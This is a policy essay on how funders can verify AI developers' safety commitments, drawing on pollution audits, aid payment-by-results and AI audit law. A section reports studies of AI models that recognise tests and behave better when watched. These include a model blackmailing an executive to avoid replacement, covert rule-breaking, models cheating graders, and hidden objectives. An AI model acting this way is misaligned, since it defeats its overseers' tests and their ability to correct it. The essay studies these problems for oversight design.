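Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
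- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of money from the factory.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges turned up unannounced to repeat a fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

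The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of those factories without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements showed that only 41 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings were false passes. The new system cut this rate by about 80 percent.

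These figures give a rough estimate of p, the chance of catching a breach. If auditors rarely failed a factory that had met the limit, they caught about 35 percent of violations under the old system and about 86 percent under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

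Factories in the new system also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

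Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator treated them much more harshly. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when readings were less than 50 percent over the limit, so a factory slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

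The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Roughly three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year under either system. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

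The regulator was convinced, and Gujarat's guidelines have required random assignment of auditors since 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network.

### What carries over to AI

AI assessments are prone to the same conflict of interest. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and AI developers usually arrange their own outside assessments too. Gujarat's old system already had certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off, which suggests that these measures do little by themselves.

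Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy for AI, because it relied on an agreed measure of pollution. Two competent teams sampling the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, so the researchers could treat a repeat measurement as the correct one. There is no such measure of overall AI safety. If one auditor finds a developer's safeguards adequate and another disagrees, the payer can't tell which of them was careless. Paying them to agree would only encourage each to guess what the other will say.

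Narrow claims, like pollution readings, can be checked by measuring again. A second team can rerun a named test on the same version of a model, or add up the chip-hours in a log again. The scores may differ a little by chance, but an auditor that repeatedly reports better results than the second team finds needs to explain the difference. A payer could therefore use repeat measurements to check much of the invented deal, though not to decide whether a project was really safety research.

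Random assignment also works best with many similar auditors and many similar clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and an auditor may need months to understand how one of them works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn about a client. For example, an auditor could audit the same developer for three years before another auditor has to take over.

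Factories also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day. A developer could likewise put its most careful staff on a project while auditors were watching. This is harder if the auditor asks for records from a randomly chosen past week, because the developer can no longer change how it behaved then. It could still change the records without being caught, unless it had stored them in a way that reveals tampering.

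### How much can an AI auditor see?

Honest auditors are of little use without access to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it must trust the developer.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Ready (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | Already |
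| 2. Moderate | Months | Some access to the inside of models, samples of training and test logs, computing records, records of decisions, wider interviews | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
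| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice, checks on the chips themselves | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assume that someone invests heavily in the necessary technology soon. The study recommends the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

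Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. At the first level, the auditor largely takes the developer's word, which is a poor fit for a paid commitment because the payer wants an audit in case that word is wrong. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. This can catch a developer that ran a test ten times and reported only the best score, but the auditor still assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving it.

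The audits that a payer can buy now or fairly soon are therefore best at catching careless or somewhat selective developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and a large reward for claiming to have done the work is such an incentive.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to audits. An audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels, though these estimates are very uncertain. A $1 million audit would equal 1 percent of the reward in the invented deal, well below the 3.6 percent that monitoring and verification cost in the British sanitation programme.

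An audit's findings can also be accurate but give a false picture of the company. The auditor might test the public model while employees use a riskier version internally. The developer might relax a filter a week after the audit, or protect its public service well but leave the model weights badly guarded. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

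A payer that bought a specific commitment can rely on a narrower audit. The auditor doesn't need to assess the developer's whole safety culture, but does need to know that the list of models is complete, which may require computing records from across the company. The finding will also stay true for longer. A conclusion that a system is well protected may be out of date within days, whereas a finding that the developer ran a test in March will still be true in December.

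### Auditors who stay

At the third level, auditors stay with a company for years and review major decisions as they happen. They could follow the discussion as managers decide what to do about a model that failed a test. For checking a commitment to withhold failing models, this would be much better than reading meeting minutes, which someone can write to suit the decision.

Staying for years can also make auditors less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. To limit this risk, Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at this level, and that an oversight body receive the full reports and be able to inspect the audit itself.

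An auditor who arrives only after something has gone wrong knows roughly what to look for, and may be able to use good logs to reconstruct which systems did what, and when. But this depends on what the developer happened to record. Logs of a system's actions also give little evidence of whether employees had noticed a warning earlier, so the auditor would need messages and interviews as well.

### Trade secrets

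Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors this access. A stolen copy of a model's weights could be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and an auditor that works for several developers might unintentionally pass ideas between them.

Other industries already handle secrets of this kind. Companies considering a merger let a separate team read confidential files in an isolated digital room, and keep that team out of decisions where the information would create a conflict. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, use monitored laptops, or divide the work so that nobody sees everything. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried a tool that uses confidential computing to keep both the model and the tests private, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

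These precautions can weaken an audit. If the auditor may not copy or keep anything, the evidence stays with the developer, and a second auditor can repeat the work only if the developer preserved it. A contract could require the developer to seal the material and store it for several years.

Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse auditors access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as standards for financial auditors already allow. A payer could write this into the contract, so that a developer fails the check if it blocks the auditor without good reason. The contract would also need a quick way to settle disputes, because some refusals will be reasonable.

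### Audits required by law

Illinois will soon test AI audits on a larger scale. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the bill. From 1 January 2028, each large developer it covers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with its own published safety framework (DLA Piper, 2026).

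According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the auditor must also have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. Whether that shift happens will depend on how far the auditors look beyond the documents. The law also measures each developer against a framework the developer wrote, so a vague framework will be easier to satisfy than a precise one.

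SB 315 offers no reward, but a payer could use the annual audit it requires. If a developer had to write its paid-for commitments into its safety framework, the audit would cover them at little extra cost. This could work for commitments to test models and withhold those that fail, which fit naturally in a safety framework. A promised share of computing power would fit less well. The payer would also have to rely on an auditor the developer hired.

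The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July 2026, would require two kinds of check. One is an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would say whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework and describe any material deviations. The developer could pay the auditor but could not make the payment depend on the result.

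The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. This organization would judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. The bill sensibly treats that question separately from whether the developer kept its promises.

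A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no agreed way to calculate this, so two honest organisations could easily reach opposite answers. A payer would therefore be unwise to tie a reward to this standard.

The procedures are more promising. The verification organisation would report at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time so the developer could not soften it first. It would have to describe any limits on its access. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to say so within seven days. Commerce could also order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings or follow up a serious incident. These resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that Commerce would decide when to order them, and auditors would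 have less to fear if it seldom did.

A verification organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. This gives it a strong reason not to assess its client too favourably, and also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which would protect its licence but make its reports less useful. The bill would shield licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. That might persuade more of them to enter the market, but it would also remove one of the usual penalties for careless work.

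### Too few auditors

Few people outside the leading AI developers know enough to audit them, and the developers can usually pay those people more than auditors can. To allow for this shortage, the FRONTIER Act delays assessments until a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first organisation able to take a client. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many of these organisations exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the industry.

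Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists, for example in computer security or biology, so that no single firm needs every skill. They also want an accreditation scheme and a non-profit organisation, with government-approved standards, to audit the auditors. These would raise standards, but strict entry requirements could keep the number of auditors small for longer.

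The shortage of auditors can make it easier for them to be honest, because an auditor with a long waiting list can risk annoying a client. But when there are only a few large developers, each one may provide a big share of an auditor's income, and auditors who hope to work for a developer later may hesitate to criticise it now. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, but this would make the shortage worse.

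### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act let the developer choose its auditor, and developers will probably also choose the auditors hired to meet the White House accord's December deadline. A rule that fees can't depend on the result doesn't remove the pressure on auditors to please the developer, because the developer can still hire someone else next year.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If a critical report would end the contract, writing one would cost the auditor $1 million. If someone rechecks one audit in five and always notices a false pass, then a false pass is unprofitable only if the auditor would lose at least $5 million when caught. An auditor that can't be dismissed for a critical report loses nothing by writing one, so even a small penalty is enough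 to deter a false pass.

A pooled fund would bring AI audits closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. Developers would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and a body they don't control would assign the auditors and pay them. There are too few qualified firms for fully random assignment, but the body could draw lots among the two or three that were suitable and free of conflicts, and pay another firm to repeat part of the audit.

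Developers might resist such a fund, or try to influence whoever ran it. It would be simpler for a government that is already offering a reward to hire the auditor itself, as DFID did with e-Pact. In the invented deal, it could set aside $1 million of the $100 million for this. The developer would have to accept the auditor as a condition of the money, as factories in the experiment had to accept theirs.

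An auditor hired by the payer may want to please the payer instead. Officials may prefer to hear that a programme they promoted succeeded, or that one they inherited from their opponents failed. A flat fee, a fixed term and repeat checks by someone else would help here too, as would publishing the auditor's findings before the payer decides how to respond.

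## Does paying for measured results solve the problem?

Auditing an AI developer takes access, expertise and an auditor who doesn't need the developer's approval. A payer could avoid much of this by ignoring how the developer works and paying only for a measured result. *Does payment by results work?*, a paper whose first author commissioned the British sanitation programme, explains that funders like this approach because it focuses attention on results instead of spending and moves some of the risk of failure to the recipient. Dijkstra (2023) explains in *Payment by Results in Aid* that, in economic theory, the payer doesn't need to observe the recipient's efforts if the measured result is what the payer really wants.

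Aid donors have been trying this for more than 20 years, with mixed results.

### Sanitation: results measured by the recipient

e-Pact's *Monitoring, Verification, and Evaluation Component of the WASH Results Programme* (2019) evaluates the first round of the British water, sanitation and hygiene (WASH) programme, from 2014 to 2018. The charities met most of their targets for facilities and continued use, and beat many by a wide margin. They had planned to exceed the targets to reduce the risk of missing them, although DFID paid no bonus for doing so.

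This doesn't show that the payment method worked. The programme had no comparison group of charities on ordinary grants, and the charities mostly used methods they had already tried. They also cared about their reputations and about the people they served. The evaluators, who belonged to the same consortium as the verifiers, said the programme was not a clean test of payment by results.

Because e-Pact relied mostly on the charities' own data, it checked whether their staff had been trained and understood the definitions, and how they handled late or incomplete reports. If e-Pact found a serious weakness, the charity might have to fix it before submitting a claim. E-Pact also looked for impossible figures, such as a village with more beneficiaries than inhabitants.

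They advised looking at a charity's list of households before it drew a sample, because an incomplete list might leave out the places the work was least likely to have reached. Recalculating the survey results later would not reveal the gap, because a village missing from the list can't appear in the sample.

The 3.6 percent of the budget mentioned earlier probably leaves out what the charities spent on better monitoring, so it understates the cost of the checks. Most of the charities had to make moderate or significant changes to their systems, and many found this harder than expected. Small programmes also pay proportionately more, because verifying a representative survey takes about the same effort whether it covers 500,000 people or 2.5 million.

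Much of the trouble arose because the charities began work before the parties had settled how to verify it, so e-Pact had to keep adapting its methods. At a 2016 meeting that DFID recorded, one charity's representative complained that constantly changing standards destroyed the certainty that the system was supposed to provide. The contracts also did not make clear who would bear the cost of a natural disaster or an epidemic. DFID covered some of it after negotiations that took time and money.

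The evaluators concluded that tying every payment to results was neither necessary nor optimal. They recommended paying part of the money as an ordinary grant and using a smaller part to reward performance in a few important areas.

At the 2016 meeting, the charities strongly opposed letting an independent body collect all the data. They argued that it would cost much more, that they needed the data to run their projects, and that their income would depend on surveys they didn't control. These objections are reasonable, but a recipient that measures its own results can exaggerate them.

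### Vaccines: $20 for every additional child

GAVI, an alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as immunised. A child counted as immunised after three doses of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The figures came from the governments' own administrative records.

Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared these records with household surveys. Governments in the 51 countries that received the payments reported 13.9 million additional immunised children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million. GAVI had paid $290 million, but at $20 a child, the survey figure would have justified about $150 million.

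The errors varied widely between countries. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six countries overstated their increase about fourfold, ten others more than twofold, and twenty-three by less. Eight understated it. The gap between records and surveys grew when GAVI's payments began, even after Lim and colleagues allowed for differences between countries and changes over time.

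This suggests that the money affected the reports, but not necessarily that officials lied. Clinics may have kept poor records, or health workers may have felt pressure to meet their supervisors' targets. Clist (2017), in *What works for Payment by Results Mechanisms in DFID Programmes*, adds that a government would overstate its results if it double-checked only the figures that looked too low, even if every correction were honest.

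Surveys contain errors too. The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) notes that they rely on mothers' memories and may miss some vaccinations. It also criticises the study's statistical methods as hard to follow, and points out that greed among officials doesn't explain why the eight countries under-reported. HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged* quotes a commentary that called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive".

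The size of the overpayment is therefore uncertain. But even the study's upper estimate, 9.2 million children, would leave about a third of the reported increase unexplained. GAVI froze the payments after the study came out, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments* (2008).

Vaccination probably did improve. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses survey data, which the payments gave nobody a reason to inflate, and estimates that coverage with this vaccine rose by about 8 percentage points in countries eligible for GAVI's help. That estimate covers eligibility for all of GAVI's support, not just the $20 reward. Clist cites another study that found no robust effect among countries close to the income limit for eligibility. A programme can have a real effect even when its recipients greatly overstate their results.

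GAVI could not have fixed the problem just by auditing the new figures. As Clist points out, the governments' records were attractive because they went back years, which let GAVI track progress. A heavily audited figure would have been a different measure from the earlier ones. If an audit removed exaggeration from this year's figure but not last year's, a country that had improved might appear not to have. A payer that rewards improvement therefore has to check the starting figure as carefully as the final one.

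### Where paying for results works best

Dijkstra found 867 publications on payment by results in aid, of which 48 met her criteria. Their findings on whether payment by results works are mixed. The quantitative studies often did not use independently verified data or check for manipulation, so a reported success may partly reflect better reporting rather than better results.

The British programmes that Clist reviewed show the same range. In northern Uganda, health services paid by results earned 50 percent of the available performance points, while conventionally funded ones in other regions earned 20 percent. The regions were not chosen at random, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. In Rwanda and Ethiopia, Britain rewarded governments for the number of pupils who sat exams, which pupils can do without having learned anything. Evaluators could not attribute any consistent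 improvement to the payments.

Dijkstra concludes that paying for measured results is most promising for services such as water and energy, where few steps separate the work from the result and the result is easy to measure. She is less confident about health and education. AI safety seems closer to education, because several uncertain steps separate a research project from a lower risk of disaster.

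She also finds that payment by results is most useful when the recipient doesn't already share the payer's goals, but such a recipient has more reason to game the measure. A larger reward strengthens that incentive. Donors tend to choose easy targets because they want to be sure of paying out their budgets. A government eager to announce a successful AI safety programme might do the same.

### Effort moves to whatever earns money

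Even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of the job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the payer rewards only the measured task, the worker shifts effort to it from the rest. They give the example of teachers who are paid for test scores and so spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

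Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 hours a week to split between running the tests named in a contract and searching for dangers nobody has thought of yet. The team cares equally about both, and each hour it spends on a task lowers the value it places on the next hour of that task by $2. Without a reward, it spends 50 hours on each.

Now the payer adds $100 for each hour's worth of test results. The team moves hours to testing until another hour of either task is worth the same to it, which happens at 75 hours of testing and 25 hours of searching. At $200 an hour, the team stops searching altogether, and the payer gets twice as many test results but can't measure what it lost when the searching stopped.

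Holmström and Milgrom therefore argue that a fixed payment can be better than a reward for results, even if part of the job is easy to measure. A fixed payment works only if the worker has some other reason to do the job. They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A government could pay an outside laboratory for each completed test and give the developer's safety researchers a fixed grant.

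The aid evidence shows that this effect is possible but not inevitable. At the WASH Results meeting, one charity's representative asked, "Are we focusing mainly on things that can be counted?" But Clist found that most evaluations that checked for gaming or neglect of other work found none. In Zimbabwe, for instance, clinics did not treat fewer patients for conditions outside the reward scheme. But the scheme also had little effect on the services it rewarded, so the incentive may have been too weak to do either good or harm.

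### Cars that recognised the test

Measured results can also mislead when the product behaves differently under test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars containing software that could detect laboratory emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and relaxed them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

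The laboratory measurements were accurate, and the cars would have passed again if retested the same way. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, led regulators to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the deception the following year.

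Volkswagen's case shows that an independent tester also has to measure the product under conditions that the product can't distinguish from normal use. The repeat measurements in Gujarat caught auditors who wrote down false readings, but a factory that could recognise an inspector's equipment and switch on its filters would still have passed.

### What a passed safety test shows

Suppose a government pays a developer for a year of research on preventing its models from helping with cyberattacks. The government will accept a test result as proof if the new model refuses at least 95 percent of dangerous requests. The model refuses 97 percent.

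The developer may have done the research, but the model could also have passed because it is generally more capable, as with the safety benchmarks discussed earlier. The developer might have trained it on very similar questions, or added a filter that blocks certain words. The previous model may already have scored 96 percent. Some of these explanations may not matter if the government cares only about the refusal rate, but if it wanted new research that other developers could use, it may have paid without getting any.

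The developer can also change the system after it passes the test. It can rewrite the model's standing instructions, relax a filter or give the model new tools without changing the weights, so comparing digital fingerprints of the weights would not reveal the change. The payer can reduce this problem by recording the whole configuration and repeating the test, without warning, on the service customers use.

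An auditor could at least use records to find a change the developer hid. It is harder to deal with a model that behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### Do AI models recognise tests?

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. Models judged how likely each one was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real example, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

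The study shows that models could recognise many tests when asked to, but not that they would do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. The models are also old, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models the role of an email assistant at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the assistant. In one version, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test.

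This is a large difference, but the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about a run might have affected both the conclusion and the blackmail. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested the cause more directly by altering models' written reasoning about whether they were being tested. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were in a test than when they didn't.

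In the same study, training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions reduced their rate from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. A payer might reward that result. But the training also made the model more likely to mention that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

A test can also fail to produce a usable result because the model recognizes that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the outside testing group Apollo Research noticed that early versions of the model frequently remarked that they were being tested. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it did not think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further work.

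Examining what a model does for real customers is the equivalent of driving the car on the road. An auditor could take a random sample of past conversations, with personal details removed, and compare the model's behaviour there with its test results. This would not catch every problem, since few customers ask for help with a serious crime. But a developer should not be rewarded for a test score if its model behaves much better in tests than in ordinary use.

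### When the scoring rule decides the payment

A payer also has to decide what counts as a pass. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each one. This is the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

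Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The time horizon is lower if such attempts count as failures than if they count as successes. The argument for counting them as failures is that the model did not show it could do the task properly, and the argument for counting them as successes is that finding the flaw may have taken considerable skill.

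The time horizon measures what a model can do, not how safe it is, but a contract might still use it to decide when a developer must take extra precautions. For example, a developer might be paid to strengthen its security before releasing any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. If a model's result were 11.3 hours, the developer could release it at once and keep the reward, but if the result were 71 hours, the same release would be a breach.

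The developer would have a reason to argue for whichever rule suited it. Before anyone runs the test, the contract should therefore specify how to score cheating and require the tester to report the result under the other rules too. If the results fall on both sides of the threshold, the payer could go by the stricter one. This would cause more false fails but would stop a developer from escaping its obligations because its model cheated.

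### Can a test show that something is absent?

Many safety commitments concern things that a model should not have, such as a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model lacks these things. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model without one. A test can show that a capability is present, because the tester can watch the model use it. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests work well for narrower claims, such as limits on bias.

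They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other policies, and argue that the seven they studied most closely all involve some claims that outside verifiers currently lack the access to check. This part of the argument is less secure because it depends on their judgement of what each policy requires, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

Their remedy is to look inside the model as well. They propose three kinds of evidence:

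- A probe is a simple program that reads the model's internal activity and tries to predict something about it, such as whether an answer is deceptive.
- In activation patching, researchers alter part of that activity and observe whether the behaviour changes.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training can show whether the training produced the relevant pattern.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even probes this accurate would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 answers were deceptive, a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so more than nine in ten flagged answers would be honest.

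In one game, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to its data. The winning teams had more than one advantage, so the result supports giving auditors more access but doesn't show which kind matters most.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could also game an inspection of a model's internals by training the model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. They want several methods to agree before anyone relies on the result, and they propose a voluntary trial instead of a legal requirement. They consider probes and small-scale patching feasible in secure hardware for medium-sized models, but not yet the full set of methods for the largest models.

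The best reply to them is that a payer doesn't need proof. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines on evidence that leaves some risk, and tests of AI models can similarly make a hidden objective less likely. Suppose a payer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. Such a model would recognise a test 80 percent of the time and behave well, so each test has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If the tests are independent, it would pass 20 in a row only about 1 percent of the time. After 20 passes, the payer's estimate should fall from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent.

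But the tests may share a clue, such as an unrealistic company name, so that the model recognises either all of them or none. The model would then have an 80 percent chance of passing all 20, and the payer's suspicion should fall only to about 8 percent. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether testers can design tests that don't all fail in the same way. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI might fail. It is therefore hard to know which of the two calculations applies, and a payer should not assume the favourable one.

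A payer can avoid some of this difficulty by rewarding precautions that work even if the model has a hidden objective. Researchers call this approach "control". For example, a developer might require a person to approve certain actions before the model can carry them out. A verifier can test whether the model can get around the approval step, and doesn't need to determine the model's objectives to do so. The result holds only while the developer keeps the precaution in place.

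### Why a year without accidents proves little

A government could pay a developer for each year that passes without a disaster, but a careless developer would usually collect the money.

Suppose a careless developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful one has a 0.5 percent chance. Over a two-year contract, the careless developer has about a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, and the careful one about 99 percent. If the payer initially thought the developer was equally likely to be careless or careful, two years without a disaster should raise its confidence that the developer is careful from 50 to only 52 percent.

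Waiting longer increases the payer's confidence only slowly. To be 95 percent confident that the risk of a disaster is below 1 percent a year, the payer would need about 300 years without one, assuming the risk stayed the same. It could instead observe 300 similar developers for one year, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and their models change constantly.

Frequent use can provide much better evidence about smaller harms. If a model gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, the chance of no cases in a million independent conversations would be less than one in 20,000. A clean record would be strong evidence that the rate was lower than that, if someone had examined the conversations well enough to notice bad advice.

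To judge a developer's precautions against disasters, the payer could look at near misses, such as a model getting past one safeguard before another stops it. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they provide more evidence about those precautions. But cutting the developer's reward each time it reported a near miss would give it a reason to overlook them, much as GAVI's payments gave governments a reason to overcount vaccinated children. It would be better to pay the developer for investigating and reporting near misses, and to have someone else search a sample of its logs for any it left out.

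## What can a payer do when the work was not done?

When a check shows that a developer skipped work it promised, the payer can withhold money it still owes, recover money already paid, refuse to deal with the developer again, or sue it for lying. The harsher remedies generally require more proof, and payers often use no remedy at all.

### Keeping money back and getting it back

Withholding a payment requires the least proof from the payer, because the developer has to show that it did the work. The payer doesn't need to find out why the work is missing or whether anyone lied. Withholding is also routine in programmes that pay after a check, such as DFID's sanitation programme and the chip factory awards. But a payer can withhold only what it still owes. If the developer in the invented deal has already received $80 million of its $100 million, the payer can withhold at most $20 million.

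To claw money back, the payer has to show that the developer missed a condition and that the contract provides for repayment in that case. It doesn't have to show dishonesty here either. The chip programme has a clawback for companies that do research with, or license technology to, "foreign entities of concern". AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, a proposal from a research group critical of the AI industry, quotes the rule, under which a breach "may result in recovery of up to the full amount" of the award. The Commerce Department could also recover nothing under that wording.

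Payers probably withhold money much more often than they claw it back. The Commerce Department has apparently not had to claw money back over a late factory. When it cancelled its agreement with the research nonprofit Natcast, it could not recover the money that had already gone to third parties. A payer would face the same problem with a small AI developer, which will have spent its grant on salaries and computing power long before anyone checks the work.

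### Exclusion from future awards

A government can also refuse to give a company any more contracts or grants, which US officials call debarment. An agency can normally debar a contractor for up to three years if the evidence makes fraud or a serious breach of contract more likely than not. Debarment is meant to protect the government from companies it can't trust, not to punish them, so a company may avoid it by dismissing the people responsible and improving its controls. An agency can still buy from a debarred company if it has a compelling reason.

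Debarment most threatens a company that depends on government contracts and is easy to replace. The leading AI developers have many private customers, and the government has few alternatives to them. A settlement can also leave open whether a company will be debarred. When Honeywell Aerospace settled a cybersecurity case in August 2026, the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) reserved every federal agency's right to suspend or debar the company, but did not say whether any agency would.

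### Triple damages for lying

The False Claims Act, a US law from the Civil War, punishes people who lie to get government money. The government must prove that a claim was false, that the recipient knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the falsehood mattered to the payment. If it does, the recipient owes three times what the government lost, plus a civil penalty.

A developer that reports running three of the four tests it promised has broken its commitment but hasn't lied, so it loses only what the contract specifies. If it claims to have run all four, it risks triple damages under the Act, which gives a developer that has fallen short a good reason to admit it. If a court treated the whole $100 million in the invented deal as the government's loss, the developer would owe $300 million. That would easily deter cheating if the payer checked everyone, but not if it audited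 only one developer in five.

The Act doesn't cover every reward proposed for AI developers. It excludes claims made under the tax code, so a developer that lied to get a safety tax credit would face tax penalties instead. Because the Act concerns money and property, it would probably also not cover a developer that lied to get protection from lawsuits.

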